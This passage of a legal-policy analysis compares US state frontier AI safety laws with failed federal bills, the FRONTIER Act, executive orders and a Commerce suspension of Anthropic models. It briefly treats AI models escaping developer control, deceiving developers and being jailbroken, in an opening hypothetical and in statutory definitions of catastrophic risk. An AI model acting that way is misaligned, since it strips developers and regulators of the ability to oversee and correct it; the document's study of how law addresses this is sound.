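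The Secure AI Act's definition of a security incident fits this case poorly because it concerns attacks on AI systems, and here the AI system is the attacker. Its definition of a safety incident would cover the case because the model endangered Brightwater's property. Under H.R. 9333, Marlow could report the flaw that allowed the escape, but any system for tracking the incident itself would still be under study.

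The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose Brightwater calls Marlow on 1 March with strong evidence of an incident, but Marlow confirms it only on 5 March. The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would run from the call, because it gave Marlow enough evidence for a reasonable belief, and would end on 4 March. California's 15 days run from discovery, which Marlow would date to its own confirmation, giving it until 20 March. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes New York's shorter deadline and reasonable-belief rule as improvements on California's law.

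Brightwater could report an incident without waiting for Marlow. California and the FRONTIER Act both let members of the public file reports, but officials have to review only those from developers. If Marlow missed a deadline by 30 days, it could owe up to $30 million under the FRONTIER Act and $60 million under Moran's bill, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

Moran's larger fine comes with more protection for developers that do report. The government could not use the report to regulate Marlow or as evidence against it in court, though it could still act on the information to prevent harm.

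### Where the reporting duties came from

S. 2938 cannot be the source of California's definition, because the legislature had passed SB 53 before Hawley introduced his bill. New York's 72-hour rule was already in the version its legislature passed in 2025. The federal incident bills of 2024 were early enough, but they contain no deadline, no duty and no rules specific to frontier developers. At most they could have suggested the idea of collecting reports on AI incidents.

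California had a nearer source for incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom convened an expert working group after vetoing SB 1047, the state's 2024 frontier AI bill. The group's June 2025 report recommended incident reporting, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #63*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to implement the report. In Illinois, State Representative Daniel Didech of Buffalo Grove said the Illinois bill's provisions "closely mirror" the law in New York and California, according to WAND's *AI regulation*.

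The 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines have an obvious precedent in the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. It gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a major cyber incident once they reasonably believe one has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* also compares the Illinois rule to state data breach laws. The Warner-Tillis bill mentions the 2022 act only to avoid duplicating its requirements. For a state drafter who wanted a short compulsory deadline, the 2022 act would have been a better model than the failed bill.

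The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty almost certainly comes from state law. Its deception clause repeats California's with small changes, and its clause on catastrophic harm is identical. Like California's law, it requires reports to give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same required contents for Illinois reports, and a deadline that runs from learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", a phrase the FRONTIER Act also uses. Obernolte cosponsored Ross's bill in 2024, but the reporting duty in his own bill takes nothing from Ross's.

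The FRONTIER Act may lack injury conditions simply because the House drafters reversed California's concession, since earlier versions of SB 53 had covered more incidents that caused no harm. The similarity to S. 2938, which also counts loss of control without an injury, is therefore not clear evidence of influence.

Of the mandatory reporting requirements, the one in Moran's bill is the most likely to derive from an earlier federal bill. It covers many of the same dangers as Hawley's S. 2938, including deception, resistance to shutdown, weapons and the automation of AI research. But the two bills share no distinctive wording, and AI safety researchers had been discussing all of these dangers for years, so Moran's staff could have drawn up the list without using Hawley's bill.

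California's legislators expected Congress to act eventually. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is equivalent or stricter. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and left California's law in force, the Act's reporting rule would probably qualify.

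## State statutes and the direction of borrowing

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, while the comparable bills in Congress have all failed or stalled. Members of Congress proposed licensing, government testing and a power to block releases, but none of the three states enacted any of these. Their laws instead require developers to publish their own safety plans and report on their own models, which none of the federal bills of 2024 and 2025 would have done. In 2026, House drafters copied long passages of state law into the FRONTIER Act.

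### The order of events

| Date | States | Federal government |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | | Blumenthal and Hawley publish their licensing framework |
| October 2023 | | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| February 2024 | Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California | |
| April 2024 | | Romney's group publishes its framework; Cantwell introduces S. 4178 |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | House committee approves H.R. 9497 and H.R. 9720 |
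| December 2024 | | Romney's group introduces S. 5616 |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | The 118th Congress ends and its bills expire |
| June 2025 | California's expert group reports; New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | |
| July 2025 | Wiener rewrites SB 53 | Senate rejects a moratorium on state AI laws |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce S. 2938 |
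| March 2026 | Governor Hochul signs the final RAISE Act | |
| June 2026 | | Obernolte and Trahan release their discussion draft |
| July 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act |

SB 1047 cannot have borrowed from S. 5616, because Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 ten months earlier. Of the federal documents in the table, only the Blumenthal-Hawley framework and Biden's order came before SB 1047. SB 53 came late enough to borrow from the 2024 federal bills. Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), four days after the last of those bills expired.

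The states were free to act partly because a different federal proposal failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* recounts. Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later.

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized its requirements a year after the veto. Before training a covered model, developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol that included cybersecurity measures and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and the bill would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.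 Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors, and operators of computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards.

The fines for harm depended on the cost of training. If Marlow, the invented developer, had spent $200 million on computing to train a model that injured somebody, it could have owed up to $20 million for a first offense and $60 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

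SB 1047 resembled S. 5616 more closely than any of the three enacted laws does. Both bills combined the same compute threshold with an assessment before release, a ban on releasing dangerous models and checks on computing customers. If one drew on the other, Romney's staff drew on Wiener's bill, but there is no direct sign that they did. The bills differed on the main point, which was who would decide whether a model could be released. Under S. 5616, a federal official could have prohibited a release. Under SB 1047, the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state attorney general could have sued if it judged wrongly.

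In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for focusing on the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and for lacking an empirical basis. But he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he thought a California-only approach might be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". He then asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group.

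The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. The next month, Wiener amended SB 53 to incorporate its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The state Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May, when the bill still lacked most of its frontier AI provisions. The Assembly passed the rewritten bill by 45 votes to 7 in September.

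### The sources that California named

A state law can borrow openly from a failed federal bill, and a committee analysis is a natural place to acknowledge the borrowing. The Assembly committee's 29-page analysis of California's SB 53 (2025) does not mention any federal AI bill, and neither do the legislature's findings at the start of the act. The state Senate's floor analysis lists only SB 1047 as related or prior legislation, and neither Wiener's statement nor the sponsors' letter of support in that analysis names a federal bill.

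The Assembly committee wrote that SB 53 "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". The EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and it lets regulators use other measures too. California's threshold is ten times higher. The committee discusses the EU law when considering how to keep the definition of a frontier model up to date, and SB 53 directs the state's technology department to recommend changes every year.

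The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In the floor analysis, Secure AI Project and its allies call the expert report the foundation of the bill and match four of the report's recommendations to parts of the bill: published safety protocols, reports on each model's risk assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They trace some of what the protocols must contain to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose.

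Company policies were another source. According to the findings in AGORA's copy, the major developers had already made published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them reported consistently. Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the Assembly committee that the requirements "would formalize practices" it and many other frontier companies already followed. It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published plan for testing models and adding safeguards as the models become more capable.

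A federal bill is therefore unlikely to have been an important source for SB 53. A missing citation doesn't prove this, though, because SB 53 contains wording from a source that the Assembly committee's analysis never mentions. It defines a frontier model by "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which comes from Executive Order 14110. Wiener may have taken this wording from SB 1047 without thinking of the order. A phrase from a federal bill could have entered the text in the same way, but the definitions and duties in SB 53 don't contain any distinctive wording from S. 5616 or the other failed bills.

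New York's and Illinois's provisions resemble those in other states' laws. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while California's SB 53 was still changing, and the California committee compared the two bills. Both required a safety framework and reports of serious incidents. New York's 2025 version did not require a report on each released model, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version was closer to California's law and had lower fines. Illinois followed the other two states.

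### What the state laws require

SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it protects model weights and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The state sets no standard for any of them, so a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it, although journalists and competitors could read the plan.

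Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The basic report covers details such as intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and, every three months, send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a serious danger, or a violation of the law's disclosure rules, to the state attorney general or a federal authority without retaliation. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the complaint. The last round of amendments removed this protection for contractors, including outside red-teamers.

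In the table, the entries for New York and Illinois rely mainly on Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state laws.

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final | SB 315 | S. 5616 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Yes, redacted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Public report on each new model | Assessment records, redacted | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Apparently not | Yes | No | No |
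| Outside audit of the developer | Yes | Removed before passage | No | Yes | No | No |
| Government review or testing before release | No | No | No | No | Yes, with power to prohibit | Yes, but no need to pass |

The state laws differ from the federal bills in the last row. SB 53 does not let officials examine a model before release or block its release. Descriptions of the New York and Illinois laws don't mention these powers either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills from Michigan and Massachusetts also focus on publishing safety frameworks.

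The nearest federal precedent for the published plan is the risk management program that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023 as a condition of a license. Without a license requirement, a company keeps and publishes the plan, but no official has to approve it.

SB 1047 would have required audits, and audit requirements reappeared in later legislation after it failed, but it was a state bill. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but Wiener removed the requirement to reduce opposition. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in 2026, and the FRONTIER Act has one too. The expert report also favored independent evaluation, so Illinois may not have taken the idea from SB 1047.

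### Influence without borrowed text

Congress could still have influenced the states without supplying wording. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework came out five months before SB 1047, after widely reported hearings. A state legislator who followed those hearings could have concluded that frontier models needed their own law, and then written one that differed from the framework. The smoking study suggests that such influence is most likely in states with well-staffed legislatures, such as California.

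Federal proposals may also have influenced state law through the companies, which wrote their first safety frameworks while Congress was discussing licensing. If they did so partly to show that licensing was unnecessary, the threat of a federal law contributed to the practices that California later made compulsory. This seems plausible, but nothing in the SB 53 analyses supports or contradicts it.

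Even so, any influence would have come largely from the hearings and the general prospect of regulation. The states' agenda also differed noticeably from that of the federal bills, which would be surprising if those bills had guided the states. ChatGPT's success and the companies' own warnings could have prompted both Congress and the states to act.

The evidence that congressional inaction mattered is stronger. Newsom raised it in his veto message, and Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". But Congress would have been just as inactive if no member had written a frontier AI bill, so a failed bill added to the states' motive to legislate only if its failure made the inaction more visible.

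### From state law to the FRONTIER Act

Federal drafters have also borrowed from state laws, as a sponsor's office has described. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that the June discussion draft would "federalize leading frontier safety laws" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, and its definitions follow California's closely.

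| Part of the definition | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk: scale | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | The same, almost word for word |
| Catastrophic risk: weapons | "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | "assistance that is not publicly available"; adds cyber weapons |
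| Catastrophic risk: autonomy | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" |
| Catastrophic risk: crimes | "murder, assault, extortion, or theft, including theft by false pretense" | The same, with "such" before the second "theft" |
| Catastrophic risk: control | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | "evading control of such developer or a user of such model" |
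| Catastrophic risk: exclusions | Publicly accessible information; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | The same three, almost word for word |
| Frontier developer: who | "a person" | "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" |
| Frontier developer: act | "has trained, or initiated the training of" | The same |
| Frontier developer: computing power | "has used, or intends to use" enough to meet "the technical specifications" | "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications" |
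| Frontier AI framework | "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" | The same |

California's SB 53 contains the first 58 words of the federal definition of catastrophic risk in the same order, interrupted only where it writes out "one billion dollars" before giving the figure. The two Senate testing bills, S. 5616 and S. 2938, share much less wording with each other.

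The exclusions help date the copying because California added them late. The Assembly committee lists them among the changes made to address opposition, and also mentions a late exemption for falls in the value of a company's shares. The U.S. Congress text includes that exemption in its definition of property. The House drafters therefore worked from the final version of SB 53 or from a state law that had copied it, such as New York's.

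Eight of the ten subjects that California requires in a safety plan also appear in the federal list, in the same order. One of the two missing subjects is the application of safeguards, yet a later item in the federal list still refers to "such mitigation". The House drafters may have deleted the subject and missed the reference. They also kept California's schedule for reports on internal use, which is every three months or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

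The House drafters used California's definition of "deploy", although S. 5616 and S. 2938 contained a federal one. California's definition concerns making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The drafters added "in interstate or foreign commerce", as they did in several other definitions, presumably because Congress's power to regulate companies rests largely on its authority over such commerce.

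Some of the changes could matter. California's law covers a developer that intends to use enough computing power, so Marlow would be covered on the first day of a training run planned for 3 × 10^26 operations. The federal text leaves out intended use, so Marlow could argue that it was not covered until the run passed 10^26. California's law also counts the revenue of companies that control a developer "directly or indirectly". The federal definition of an affiliate includes only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it would exclude a parent company that owned Marlow directly, which the drafters almost certainly did not intend.

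The text moved closer to the state laws between June and July. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the June draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident or treat a model's deception of its developer as a reportable incident. The July bill does both. It also adds a registration duty that resembles the ownership filings New York and Illinois require.

The FRONTIER Act numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but some provisions refer to them by letter. The definition of a frontier developer, for example, refers to "subsection (l)", which doesn't exist. The reference makes sense if an earlier draft used letters, because L is the twelfth letter and the twelfth definition is for a frontier model. The other lettered references fit too. California's SB 53 also letters its definitions, but its definition of a frontier model is at (i). The letters therefore suggest an earlier draft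 of the federal bill and aren't evidence of copying from SB 53.

### The preemption clause

The House drafters copied the state laws into a bill that would displace them. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption before persuading Trahan. Using provisions that Democratic governors had already signed into law may have made the agreement easier to reach, although neither sponsor has given that as the reason.

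The clause forbids states to adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

1. disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, which covers California's published plans and transparency reports;
2. outside audits and verification, which covers the Illinois audit;
3. incident reporting, which covers the reporting duties in all three states.

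The summary of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives the same three laws as examples. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules.

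California might argue that the duties it enacted in 2025 are not "new" and that it can keep enforcing them. The summary supports the opposite reading, as does the ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them, but a court would start with the text.

Whistleblower protection would probably survive because the clause covers disclosures and reports by a developer, and an employee who goes to the attorney general is not the developer. This matters because the FRONTIER Act, unlike the June draft, has no whistleblower rules of its own.

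The June draft had a broader clause that would have blocked state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, but only for three years. Trahan's office expected it to displace California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The July clause has no end date, but it would probably leave AB 2013 in place because it covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk.

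The sponsors say developers need a single standard. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, contrasts the bill with "a fifty-state patchwork". So far, states have passed three similar frontier safety laws. Their deadlines differ, and only one requires audits. The argument for a single standard would be stronger if more states passed conflicting laws.

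Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the June draft because it would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. His objection also applies to the July bill, particularly to models below its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill's duties apply only above that threshold, but its preemption clause covers developers of any AI model.

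Suppose Marlow trains a specialized biology model with 10^25 operations, and the model turns out to be dangerous. Marlow would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, and the Under Secretary could not extend the bill to cover the model because she may only raise the threshold. California could not require a safety plan for the model either, even though the state legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Trahan's later rewrite would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules, so it would probably leave California free to act.

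## Executive actions with similar functions

While the frontier AI bills failed or stalled, two presidents used executive orders and older laws to do some of what the bills proposed. Executive orders rarely copy the text of bills, so evidence of any link has to come from the sequence of events, what each action required of companies, and the reasons officials gave.

### Executive Order 14110 and the 10^26 threshold

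President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, seven weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework and before any of the bills of 2024 and 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or intended to. These are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. The companies had to report:

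1. their training activities and plans, and how they protected the training process;
2. who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those;
3. the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and capacity.

Biden's order directed Commerce to define the models and clusters it covered. Until Commerce did so, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The order therefore covered a specialized biology model trained with 10^25 operations, which the FRONTIER Act would leave out. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center.

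The reporting duties were based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. A separate part of the order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for economic sanctions. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models and to make sure that foreign resellers verified their customers' identities. Neither part gave officials the power to stop a release, so a company could report alarming test results and still release the model.

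S. 5616 came almost fourteen months after the order and shares more with it than the 10^26 figure. The bill also uses the order's 10^20 figure for data centers, and it would similarly have required owners to report where those centers were and imposed checks on foreign cloud customers. One shared figure would be weak evidence of borrowing, but two, attached to the same kinds of duty, make it very probable that the order was the source.

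S. 2938 may also have drawn on the order for more than its threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal assigned testing to the Energy Department, and the order had already directed the Energy Secretary to develop tools for evaluating whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The order had also directed NIST to help make testbeds available in coordination with the Energy Department, which is close to what Cantwell's S. 4178 later proposed. S. 2938 and Romney's S. 5616 added compulsory testing, and S. 5616 also added a power to prohibit a release.

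Of the federal proposals, only the 2023 framework came early enough to have influenced the order. But the order's reporting section mentions no bill or framework, and it omits licensing, the framework's central idea. Given the order's length, drafting was probably well under way by September 2023.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending its instructions for Commerce to collect reports from developers and write the rules for cloud providers. The two statutes behind those instructions are still in force, so a later president could try to use them again. The AI Safety Institute continued under a new name. By the end of September 2025, both California's SB 53 and S. 2938 used the order's threshold.

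### Evaluation under the AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. White House officials expected to carry it out over the next six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The plan recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the developers, and assess AI systems from rival countries. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan and lists model evaluations among the agency responses.

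These tasks overlap heavily with those in S. 4178 and H.R. 9497, but they can be explained without the failed bills. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had announced the center's testing role seven weeks before the plan came out. Senator Young's office acknowledged that the plan influenced the 2026 revision of S. 4178.

### Voluntary access before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which brought back a form of government review before models are released. The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

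The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before those partners receive the model, and public release may come some time later.

This does roughly what the review in S. 5616 would have done, but it is voluntary, and most of the details differ. The order selects models by their cyber capabilities instead of their training computation, so it would not cover a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. The NSA makes the decision. Commerce, which would have run the review under S. 5616, is only consulted, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

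An earlier draft looked slightly more like Romney's bill. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures. The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). S. 5616 also had a 90-day review, but this is weak evidence of a connection because 90 days is a very common interval in federal documents (Biden's order uses it several times), and in the draft it was a limit on access rather than a deadline for a decision.

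Trump's AI order has closer sources than the failed bill provisions. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* compares the new system with Biden's because both give the government a view of powerful models before public release. The two orders do share that purpose, although Biden's required test results and Trump's offers access to the model itself. Anthropic's conduct is probably an even closer source. According to the Miami Herald, the company had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. Trump's order covers cyber capabilities and early access for trusted partners, and it looks like an attempt to make that kind of release a regular procedure.

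The administration kept the resulting framework confidential, so outsiders could not compare it with any bill. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking Trump to publish it.

### The clause against licensing

Section 3(c) of the June order states that the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. No federal agency was then proposing to license AI models, so the clause may have been written to rule out the licensing sought in earlier failed proposals, including Blumenthal and Hawley's.

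The clause's position in the order supports this. Executive orders usually end with general provisions that preserve existing agency powers and deny any right to sue over the order, which here are in section 5. The licensing clause is instead in the section on frontier models, and it lists three specific kinds of requirement. War on the Rocks described the order as "going out of its way" to disclaim a mandatory regime.

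The clause can also be read as routine caution. "Nothing in this section shall be construed" is standard legal phrasing, and a president cannot create a licensing power that no statute provides. A lawyer drafting a voluntary program might add such a clause to keep officials from treating the program as compulsory. BGR Group found only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order, the shorter access period and the role for Commerce. The clause was therefore probably in both, and doesn't seem to have been a late concession to Sacks and the others who objected in May.

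The first reading seems better, because a clause this specific suggests that the drafters had an actual proposal or fear in mind. The clause still doesn't point to a particular bill, since opponents of licensing had many targets. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, written by one such opponent later that month, attributes the idea to Anthropic, not to any senator. If the clause is evidence of influence, the influence came from the licensing debate as a whole, to which the 2023 framework was one contribution.

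### How Commerce suspended two models

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic. The order did not prevent this, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes, and Commerce used a different law.

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model, on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The letter, signed by Lutnick, required a license for any such access "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cited a copy seen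 by Bloomberg. Commerce did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a license because an export might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Commerce sends these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

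Using one to control access to an AI model was new. Export law covers transfers to a foreigner inside the United States, called "deemed exports", only if the exporter releases controlled technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot user receives neither, because the user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

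The government's best reply is distillation, which means training a rival model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. If a foreign laboratory can extract a model's abilities this way, access to the model transfers some of the technology. But the regulations exclude compiled software from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favorable to the government. He considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

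The facts remained unclear. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It described the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and said other companies' models could do the same. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a different explanation, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but this came from a single source and Anthropic says nobody raised it. An official quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said the administration had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

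On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners the same day, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The suspension had lasted 18 days. The government never published a standard for what triggered the suspension or what Anthropic did to end it, as the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) complained.

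### The suspension and the failed bills

Among the failed and stalled bills, S. 5616 offered the closest equivalent to this power.

| | S. 5616 | Commerce letter of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Review before release | Three days after Fable 5's release |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Two named models |
| Ground | Weapons and cyber risks found in an evaluation | Emerging technology; risk of military-intelligence use |
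| Who loses access | Everyone | Foreign nationals; in practice, everyone |
| Time limit | 90 days for the review | None |
| Reasons | Explanation within five days | No specific reasons in the letter |
| Ways to contest it | Second review, then appeal to the Secretary | License application or lawsuit |

The export power is narrower than the one Romney proposed in that it applies only to foreign nationals, so a developer that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. It is otherwise wider, because Commerce needed no compute threshold, standard evaluation or deadline to use it. It also went beyond the testing duty in S. 2938.

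S. 5616 might not have prevented the episode. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it. If so, a voluntary review similar to Romney's had already taken place, and the concern arose or became serious only afterwards.

I see no sign that the failed bills suggested the suspension.

Lutnick's letter relied on export law, and the practice of sending such letters to chip companies is a much closer source for it than the failed bills. The absence of a frontier AI statute probably mattered, because officials who wanted to stop a release had no direct power to do so and had to find an older law they could adapt.

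The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress, would give the Commerce Department power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill's existence as a sign that Commerce did not yet have that power. Courts tend to give such inferences little weight, since members of Congress may propose a bill only to clarify what the law already allows.

The suspension seems to have influenced legislation more than the reverse. On 18 June, four House members, including Obernolte and Lieu, the sponsors of H.R. 9497, asked Lutnick for his legal authority, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) also asks whether Commerce followed the interagency process in the 2018 act. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told another House committee in July that there had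 been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks after signing that letter. Its emergency orders require written findings, a hearing and expiry dates, none of which Anthropic received in the June suspension. The suspension is a more obvious source for those protections than the appeals in S. 5616, unless the sponsors had already planned them. Anthropic had asked for something similar on the day of the suspension, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

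### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

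IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the accord's four commitments: each company will monitor its models for dangerous capabilities during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the process. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own.

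This has little in common with S. 5616 or S. 2938, which would have given the central role to government officials. The outside auditor has closer precedents in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, both from July 2026. The arrangement also looks like corporate accounting, where public companies have internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a board audit committee. Executives and their lawyers would have known that model independently of any AI bill.

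The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. If a bill did so, its drafters could work from the accord, which six companies signed, and would have little reason to use the 2023 and 2024 proposals for that part of the text.

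## Defense and intelligence bills as carriers

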